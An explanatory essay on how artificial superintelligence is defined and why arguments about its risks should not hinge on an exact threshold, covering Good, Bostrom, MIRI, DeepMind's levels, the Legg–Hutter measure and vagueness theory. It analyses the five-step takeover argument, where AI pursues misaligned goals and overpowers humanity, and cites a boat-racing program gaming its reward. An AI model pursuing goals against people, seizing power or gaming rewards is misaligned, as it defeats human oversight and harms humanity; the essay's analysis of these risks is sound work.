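# Defining artificial superintelligence so that arguments about its risks do not depend on an exact threshold

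## What artificial superintelligence is and how risk arguments use it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would be far more capable than humans across almost all cognitive tasks. Writers usually contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Neither term has a precise meaning. Writers disagree about which humans to compare the AI with (a typical adult, the best specialist in each field, or everyone working together) and how far ahead the AI has to be. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often treating AGI, superintelligence and an older term, "ultraintelligence", as interchangeable.

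Several leading AI companies say they intend to build ASI, and a well-known argument is that doing so would probably end in catastrophe, possibly in human extinction. The argument often involves a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a system changes category, for example from safe to dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants an international halt to ASI development. In *The Problem*, an essay first published in February 2025, MIRI equates the arrival of ASI with the point of no return and concedes that this point is difficult to predict.

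### From the ultraintelligent machine to superintelligence

Most definitions of artificial superintelligence descend from one by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than its human designers and could produce a better machine. Its successor could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

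Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his inference depends only on the ability to design AI. A machine that was better than all human engineers at designing AI would start the same process even if it wrote mediocre poetry. How far the process would go depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

Good was hopeful about such a machine. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that "the sign is uncertain". He also wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was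 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that much of the later writing on risk concerns.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" in place of Good's term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), he still compared superintelligence with the best human brains.

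The version most people now quote comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats this definition, which "tentatively" calls an intellect superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It compares the intellect with humans rather than the best human brains, and does not specify how much counts as "greatly" or whose interest determines the domains. In the longer passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces, Bostrom deliberately leaves open how anyone would build the intellect and whether it would be conscious, because his concern is with its causes and effects. He also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly outperform people in one area and are useless outside it.

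A survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 shows how easily one term can be substituted for another. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups of experts and received 170 replies. To avoid the phrase "human-level", they asked about "high-level machine intelligence", a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. The next step up was machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. This is stricter than the definition in Bostrom's book in saying "every human" rather than "humans", but looser in saying "most professions" rather than "virtually all domains". The median estimate of the chance of reaching that step within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence was 75%. Respondents' answers about consequences, which averaged 18% for an existential catastrophe,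 appear under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", but respondents were told to assume only that high-level machine intelligence would exist. Because the question was about the long run, some may well have had superintelligence in mind, but it is impossible to tell how many from the figure.

MIRI's recent definitions are more demanding than Bostrom's. *The Problem* defines ASI as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Bostrom's "virtually all" has become "all", and the examples have shifted from mental capacities such as wisdom towards economic and military ones. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, was less strict about the wording when Spencer Greenberg interviewed him in May 2026 for Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Bourgon said that people want a crisp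 definition, but he does not think there is one standard. He roughly defined ASI as a system better than any human at every cognitive task, and likely better than all humans combined. He added that picturing Einstein understates the gap, and that he has in mind something closer to the difference between an average person and a mouse or an ant. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a different bar by comparing ASI with large organisations of humans, which Bostrom did not count as superintelligences.

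### The argument in five steps

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in more than one way. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates accidents and misuse, such as someone using AI to create a lethal pathogen, from cases in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. Superintelligence belongs mainly to the second group, and even there the usual scenario, on that paper's account, assumes AGI "or even" superintelligence. Proponents state the argument in different ways, but most versions come close to this:

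1. Developers can build ASI and, on their present course, will.
2. ASI will pursue goals.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones people would want it to have.
4. If its goals bring it into conflict with humanity, ASI will prevail.
5. The result will be a catastrophe for humanity, up to and including extinction.

Confidence in the argument varies widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof. Each step of the argument depends on the word "superintelligence" in a different way.

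**Building it.** MIRI bases its claim that AI will not stop at human level on AI's record in narrow tasks and on hardware. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player in three days without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is decent evidence that once a machine can do a task, human ability is no natural stopping point. It is weaker evidence that a machine will surpass people in *all* capacities, since falling short in one domain would keep a system outside MIRI's definition. How hard premise 1 is to establish therefore depends heavily on which definition the reader has in mind.

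**Pursuing goals.** MIRI calls a system "goal-oriented" if it persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. The chess program Stockfish qualifies within chess because it keeps playing toward a win, finding another plan when an opponent blocks one. MIRI argues that success at long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world requires the same persistence, so any system able to succeed at them will show it. This argument applies to any system competent at long tasks, even if it is not superhuman at everything. Stockfish lacks that competence outside chess. The argument can be disputed on other grounds: Bales and colleagues cite Eric Drexler, who holds that developers could and should create advanced AI without such goals.

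**The argument that AI systems could have the wrong goals** rests partly on the fact that developers train neural networks and then see what they learn, rather than writing goals into them directly. Bales and colleagues describe a program that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. This failure did not require superintelligence. Superintelligence becomes relevant through the objection that a mind so far above ours might also see what is right. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a Kantian tradition in ethics connects greater rationality with better moral understanding. By contrast, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, where intelligence means skill at finding effective means to an end.

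Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two different senses here. As Bales and colleagues report their view, orthogonality may hold for skill at finding means, but a system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence that includes reflecting on its own goals, and such a system might not keep an arbitrary goal for long. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such moral self-examination. That reply seems right, but it shows only that humans can pose such a threat without that self-examination, and the original claim was about what to expect from machines.

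Of the argument's steps, the claim that AI would prevail over humans depends most on the word "superintelligence". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* recounts the argument that superintelligent systems would have the power to end human existence simply "given their superior intelligence". MIRI describes some of the mechanism, asking readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, so that each week yields roughly two hundred years of scientific work. MIRI grants that waiting for experiments would slow this down, but still expects the technological lead to decide any conflict, as it would between a modern army and an eleventh-century one.

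Greenberg raised a common doubt with Bourgon, asking why intelligence should bring power when the smartest people do not run the world. Bourgon answered that he counts persuasion among the capacities he is talking about, whether or not people call it intelligence. Defined this way, a superintelligence is formidable almost by definition. But premise 1 becomes harder to establish, because developers would have to produce AI with skill in persuasion and strategy as well as in science.

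Bales and colleagues reach premise 4 from weaker assumptions. They say a system needs only to be very good at various tasks that help in gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability", and that the argument does not rely on any unified notion of general intelligence. They also describe two ways AI could gain power without being superior to individual people. A large enough population of cooperating AIs might prevail by numbers, since copies of software are cheap, and humans might hand over power voluntarily, as when a military gives AI control of its drones.

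**Ending in catastrophe.** An AI could prevail and still leave people alone, so this step needs a reason to expect that it would harm them. MIRI argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and that humans both depend on those resources and could build a rival. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a version of the step that hardly depends on intelligence. It starts from the claim that humans could not survive in most of the Earth's possible states. It concludes that deploying "prepotent" AI, roughly AI that transforms the Earth in ways people cannot stop, would probably leave the Earth in a state humans could not survive, unless someone had worked to make the AI safe.

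The more a definition demands, the easier it is to believe premise 4, that the system would prevail, and the harder it is to show premise 1, that someone will build it. With Bourgon's comparison to mice and ants, premise 4 looks close to obvious, but premise 1 becomes a very large claim. With a system modestly better than the best experts, premise 1 looks close to obvious and premise 4 becomes the very large claim. The argument is sound only if a single description of the AI makes every premise true. Someone who pictures a modest system when accepting premise 1 and a godlike one when accepting premise 4 has accepted claims about two different systems.

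### Three ways to define the system

A *level-based* definition places a system above some point on a scale of general ability, usually relative to humans. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, rates ability in any one domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman (better than all humans by a significant margin) or optimal (impossible to improve). A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. The definition allows for optimal performance because of games like noughts and crosses, in which a competent human can always force a draw. Good's and Bostrom's definitions are also level-based.

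A *property-based* definition lists particular internal capabilities without requiring a level of general capability. The standard example is Joseph Carlsmith's "APS systems", which combine advanced capability with planning and an understanding of power.

An *outcome-based* definition classifies a system by what it could bring about. One example is "takeover-capable AI", meaning AI that could take control from humanity given its resources and the defences it faces. Whether a system qualifies depends partly on the world around it, so the same software could qualify one year and not the next if people improved their defences.

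These definitions can classify the same system differently. An AI about as able as a good human professional is not superintelligent on Yudkowsky's scale. If it can plan and is aware of what power would let it do, it might still have all the properties on Carlsmith's list. Whether a million cooperating copies of it could take over depends on what they control and who is guarding against them. A system that answers questions better than any living scientist but never acts on a plan of its own is much nearer the top of Yudkowsky's scale, but it does not meet the property-based definition.

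Some critics dismiss the whole subject because superintelligence has no settled definition. One of them, Fearon, asks how anyone can define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. The comparison shows that lacking a definition doesn't make something harmless. It does less to support the five steps above, because people could observe epidemics long before they understood viruses, and nobody has observed an ASI. To assess the argument, a reader has to check what changes in each premise if "superintelligence" has no exact boundary.

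## Why no precise definition has been agreed

Anyone who applies "smarter than humans" to a real system has to specify details that the phrase leaves out. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets. Most of the literature on these choices concerns AGI, but the same problems arise for superintelligence because most writers define it as exceeding human ability by a large margin.

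The choice of definition can move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large survey of experts whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Rewording the question without changing the definition can shift the answer by another ten to fifteen years.

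### Compared with which humans

The best-known scale comes from a group mostly at Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed these levels of performance:

- Level 0, "No AI": ordinary software such as a calculator.
- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
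- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than 100% of humans.

Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly limited task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. The general version of Level 5 is their definition of ASI.

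Morris and colleagues set Level 2 at the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults on most cognitive tasks. They would compare a system's English writing, for example, only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Most people cannot draft a contract, read Mandarin or design a bridge, so anyone who met this standard would be an extraordinary polymath. Level 2 is therefore well above ordinary human ability. Yet Genewein and colleagues, whose paper also comes from Google DeepMind and shares two authors with the earlier one, describe AGI as "median human-level" on most cognitive tasks and equate that with Level 2.

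Other researchers compare AI with different groups of people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes a definition by Hendrycks and colleagues that uses a well-educated adult as the standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would test a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that real-world work draws on abilities people usually develop through schooling.

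Definitions of superintelligence compare a system with the top of the human range, which is the hardest part to measure. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile of their sample rather than its best score because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify, and they warn that no practical sample is likely to capture everything humans can do. A few thousand volunteers will almost certainly not include the world's best chess player or its best negotiator. A tester can use rankings to find the best chess player and arrange a match, but nobody knows who the best negotiator is. A system that beats every individual may still lose to a large organisation, or to everyone working together, which is the comparison Bourgon uses.

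### Which tasks, and whether learning counts

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and how many of them a system has to master. They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. But if the pass mark were 90%, a system that failed at everything to do with persuasion and strategy might pass, and so might one that failed only at poetry and music. The second system would be far more able to prevail in a conflict with humanity.

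Some definitions choose tasks by their economic value. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". This makes measurement easier, but it counts emotional intelligence or artistic talent only to the extent that people pay for it. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Gary Marcus's five suggested tests include cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body, whereas Morris and colleagues do not require physical skills.

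Generality may also be a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the Levels of AGI scheme for dividing systems into "narrow" and "general", and proposed five degrees of generality instead. This describes real systems better, but anyone who wants a boundary for superintelligence then has to choose a point on two scales, performance and generality.

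Burnell and colleagues try to avoid an endless list of tasks by testing ten underlying faculties, including memory, reasoning, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. The resulting profile shows what percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. They admit that few good tests exist for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), and that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in practice.

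Researchers have also long disagreed about whether intelligence means doing tasks or learning to do them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes François Chollet's view that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill at unfamiliar tasks. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that people solve easily, but the best entry in the 2025 competition solved only 24% of the private set. Morris and colleagues take a middle position. They base their levels on performance but treat learning new skills as essential to generality, because nobody can prepare a system for every possible use in advance.

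The distinction between skill and the ability to learn matters for risk. If a system had superhuman skill at every task its developers had trained it on but could not learn new ones, people could defeat it by changing the situation. A system that has mediocre skills today but learns fast might be far more dangerous in a month.

### Copies, tools and a moving baseline

Software is harder to count than people, because a developer can run one copy of a model or a million, and the copies can share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues, unlike Bostrom, allow a single ASI to be a collective of millions of instances. They think it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, amount to superintelligence. If they are right, whether a model counts as a superintelligence depends partly on how many chips it runs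 on, so the same model could qualify in a large data centre but not on a single server.

Tools cause a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and users never interact with the model alone. They concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also invalidate a test. For example, a history exam no longer measures what a system can recall if the system can search the internet. At a minimum, they require that the human participants get the same tools as the AI.

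Letting the people in the comparison use AI seems fair, but it makes the human baseline move, because each better model also makes its human competitors better. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. To judge whether it is safe enough, one would want to compare it with a person driving a modern car with driver-assistance technology, since that is what it would replace. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer.

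### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action, or a probability for each possible action.
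- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next. A game of chess is an environment in which winning brings reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
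- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum, is the agent's intelligence.

Environments must be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to decision making across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

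The formula rewards breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher.

However, nobody can compute the score. Computing $K$ requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output. A computer can try the shorter programs, but some run forever, and no general method can tell which ones will. A search can therefore keep improving its estimate of $K$, but in general it cannot establish that it has found the true value. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

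The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so $K$ is only defined relative to some computer, the *reference machine*. Switching machines increases any $K$ by at most the length of a translation program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a translator 10 bits long could cut an environment's weight by a factor of up to 1,024.

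A toy example shows the effect on rankings. Suppose there are only three tasks, including a number puzzle and a negotiation. Machine 1 has a shorter program for the puzzle than for the negotiation, and machine 2 has the reverse.

| Task | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A's expected reward | Agent B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
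| Board game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Negotiation | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine 1, agent A scores (1/2 × 0.8) + (1/4 × 0.4) + (1/8 × 0.2) = 0.525, and agent B scores 0.4. On machine 2, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.55. Neither agent has changed, but B now has the higher intelligence score.

A third agent, C, with expected rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, scores 0.625 on both machines, higher than A and B. C would win with any positive weights because it does at least as well as A and B on every task and better than each of them on at least one. But when each of two agents does better than the other on some task, which one ranks higher depends on the weights.

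The choice of weights would not matter if a superintelligence, like agent C, were better across the board. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no agent is better than another across *all* computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently at some point, there is an environment that leads both of them to that point, then gives the first agent the full reward forever and the second nothing. That environment is perverse, but it is computable, so it belongs in $E$. An agent can be better across the board only on a restricted list of tasks, such as Bostrom's "domains of interest", and a person has to choose that list.

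Leike and Hutter also showed that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They say the machines behind their key constructions should count as unnatural, but attempts to define what makes a machine natural have failed so far. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may well be true in practice, and a sensible weighting would probably not put Deep Blue above a person. But the mathematics does not provide a single correct scale on which to mark the start of superintelligence.

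*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises a different objection, that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. An environment with a complexity of 100 bits has a weight of less than one in a million trillion trillion. Describing the task of running a company or a military campaign presumably takes far more than 100 bits, so the abilities that worry people most would barely affect the score.

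### Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, use the measure as a guide rather than applying it literally. They describe ASI as superhuman across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest. As a rough benchmark, they say an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It would also be about ten times faster, so it would need about a year. If there were 20,000 experts, the ASI would do better in one year than they could in 200,000 person-years.

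This definition compares the system with a group about the size of a research field or a large corporation, which avoids having to separate individuals from collectives. The 2010 cut-off keeps the human baseline fixed, and Genewein and colleagues note that such a group could not get round the test by building an ASI first.

This threshold is clearer than most, but nobody can test it directly. A test would require 20,000 experts to work for ten years without modern software, and it would have to be repeated for virtually every kind of task. In practice people would have to judge from history, for example by asking how long a research field had already spent on a problem that an AI then solved. That works fairly well for famous open problems but poorly for tasks like diplomacy, where there is no agreed record of what a large, well-coordinated team would have achieved.

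Genewein and colleagues don't think they need a precise threshold. Intelligence is a continuum under the Legg–Hutter measure, and they need only an intuitive description of AGI and ASI and a significant difference in score between them. They even accept that a system at the level of human experts across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would be "a form of" superintelligence somewhere between AGI and ASI. This is reasonable for discussing how AI might progress from AGI to ASI, but it would not help someone who had to decide whether a particular system was superintelligent. The continuum also doesn't imply that danger rises smoothly with the score, since two systems with equal scores could have very different abilities.

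Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. This definition lets people use any tools they like, which removes the problem of a moving baseline. They rejected it for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar, potentially much higher if people working with AI can keep adding something far into the superintelligent range. Second, the name could mislead readers, because even if humans could add no useful thinking, the system would still need them to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

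### Jagged capabilities

These difficulties would matter less if AI systems were equally good at everything. A system that reached human level in every task at once would meet most definitions of AGI at about the same time. Real systems have *jagged capabilities*, meaning they are far above humans on some tasks and below them on others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

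The achievements of 2026 make the peaks very high. Genewein and colleagues list several, including:

- OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid
- a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much quantum computers can speed up calculations
- the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks
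- the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, with draft repairs.

They nevertheless say that today's models have clear limitations in continual learning (building up knowledge from experience), very long tasks and robust planning, and still struggle to make decisions in interactive environments. A model that cannot remember last week's work could fail at a job even if it is very good at mathematics.

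Physical skills have lagged as well, as Morris and colleagues noted in 2023 when explaining why their definition of AGI does not require them. Their scale would not rate a model that proved famous theorems any lower for barely being able to control a robot, but the model would fail Marcus's cooking test. MIRI's definition of ASI, which covers "all capacities", would presumably exclude it too.

Researchers do not fully understand why capabilities are jagged. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the pattern to gaps in training data. It argues that some brain functions shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so models trained on records of behaviour never learn them properly. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a much smaller case, a two-layer prediction task in which the answer to the second layer depends on a result from the first. A neural network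 that learned the second layer learned the first only patchily, which explained part of its failures. Both explanations could be right, but neither yet lets anyone reliably predict where a new model will fail. *Cognitive Dark Matter* also notes that people often find the boundary of a model's abilities hard to guess.

Because AI abilities are jagged, the answer to whether AI has reached the human level depends on whether one looks at its average, best or worst results. Jaggedness also makes the order of events hard to forecast. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, because its strongest abilities will have passed the human level long before its weakest ones reach it. Morris and colleagues point out that the order in which a system acquires abilities could affect safety, since it might gain strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong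 ethical reasoning.

### Three systems under four definitions

The table below applies four definitions to a pocket calculator, a current frontier model (one of the most capable general models of late 2026), and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody can calculate the real Legg–Hutter scores, so those entries extend the reasoning about Deep Blue.

| System | Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Legg–Hutter score | Efficiency at learning new tasks (Chollet) | ASI (Genewein and colleagues) |
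|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Level 0, "No AI" | Extremely low | None | No |
| AlphaFold | Level 5, narrow | Very low | None outside its one task | No, because it is superhuman in only one domain |
| Frontier model, late 2026 | General, but its level is open to dispute without an agreed list of tasks | Unknown, probably well above the other two | Some, but weak at learning continually | No, because it is superhuman at many tasks but not virtually all |

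A calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, so on performance alone it should be a narrow Level 5 system in the Levels of AGI framework, like AlphaFold. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because they do not regard it as AI. This matches how most people use the term, but it is hard to reconcile with their principle that definitions should be based on what a system can do, not how it does it.

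The scheme does not clearly classify the frontier model. Morris and colleagues rated the leading models of September 2023 as Level 1. Current models are far better, and on many tasks they are well above Level 2. Genewein and colleagues still consider them not general enough to be AGI, which they equate with Level 2, but someone with a different list of tasks could reasonably disagree. The Legg–Hutter column also depends on a choice of what to score. That measure rewards learning during the test, so Genewein and colleagues argue for scoring the model's design together with its training process, rather than the finished model.

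Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise with the claim that current systems qualify as AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery, and Chollet's approach. Under definitions based on economic value, it could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others need to check the details, but the overall pattern is largely what one would expect from the table.

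More evidence about AI may not end such disagreements. Aguilera Briones compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are words like "art" or "democracy" that both describe something and praise it, so competent speakers keep disagreeing about them even when they agree on the facts. A company's valuation or legal obligations may also depend on whether its system counts as AGI, which gives it a financial reason to prefer one definition over another.

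A shared definition would not resolve every disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from different definitions, but that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

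## Which conclusions survive an imprecise definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think people can judge the danger from ASI without defining ASI exactly. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an answer to readers on the website for their 2025 book about the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence with fire. Someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry, and people were lighting fires long before anyone did. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" as a label for something that people can observe but do not yet understand well. The label refers to whatever explains why humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none.

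Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. If an AI did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists, a critic might say it was not "truly" intelligent because it reached its conclusions in an unfamiliar way. They grant that the critic could be right under some definitions, but the research would change the world just as much.

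The fire comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody standing in a burning forest doubts that there is a fire. The dispute about ASI is more like a dispute about whether a particular forest would burn if someone dropped a match, and settling that takes some knowledge of what burns. The chess example in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* is better because it shows that a blurred boundary can still have clear cases on both sides. Nobody can name the day when programs started playing chess at a human level, but that day had clearly passed by the time a program could easily beat the world champion.

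Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. A superhuman AI is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though it may be only mildly better, and top humans may still win at a few tasks. A superintelligent AI is so far ahead that no person or group can compete with it in any domain of practical importance. They call these definitions "very rough" but good enough for their book, where they mostly use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters in the book's takeover story, where the AI starts out only superhuman, because they think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent.

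### A test for claims with blurred boundaries

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more carefully would not settle the question. *Supervaluationism*, one theory of vagueness, calls a statement "super-true" if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. "A man of 1.8 metres is tall" is not super-true, because it is true if the cutoff for "tall" is 1.78 metres but false if it is 1.82. "Anyone taller than a tall man is also a tall person" is super-true, because it is true wherever the cutoff is.

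The same test works for claims about AI. If a claim is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary, not knowing where the boundary is doesn't count against the claim. Philosophers dispute whether super-truth is a good account of truth, but the test doesn't depend on the answer.

Whether a conclusion survives an imprecise definition depends on which boundaries are acceptable. Nobody would accept a boundary that made a pocket calculator superintelligent. For "dangerous", however, the range of acceptable boundaries has to extend quite low, because according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

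The boundaries of "superintelligent" and "dangerous" are also uncertain for different reasons. Where "superintelligent" begins depends on how people use the word, so no experiment could find the line. Whether a particular AI could overpower humanity is mostly a question of fact, even if nobody can answer it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar case of murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin, until detectives learned that twins have different fingerprints. Research could likewise narrow down the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

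### Why small steps do not make AI safe

Developers improve AI in small steps, and it is tempting to reason that since no single step turns a safe system into a dangerous one, AI never becomes dangerous. This is a version of the *sorites paradox*, a puzzle from the fourth century BC that takes its name from the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives the argument roughly as follows:

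1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain does not make a heap, two grains do not.
3. If two grains do not, three do not, and so on up to a million.
4. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

Each step looks fine, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse: a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. For AI, we would start with a system that could plainly overpower humanity, remove a little ability at a time, and conclude that a calculator could overpower humanity too. Anyone who relies on the forward version to show that AI is safe has to explain why the reverse version doesn't show that calculators are dangerous.

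Most philosophers of vagueness think the argument is faulty, but they disagree about why. Supporters of the *epistemic theory* hold that a heap begins at an exact number of grains, which nobody can discover, so one of the steps is false. Supervaluationists agree that there is some cut-off but deny that any particular number is the cut-off, because different acceptable boundaries put it in different places. Others assign degrees of truth, so that many of the steps fall very slightly short of full truth and the small errors add up. All three groups reject the conclusion, so the argument for AI safety fails whichever theory is right.

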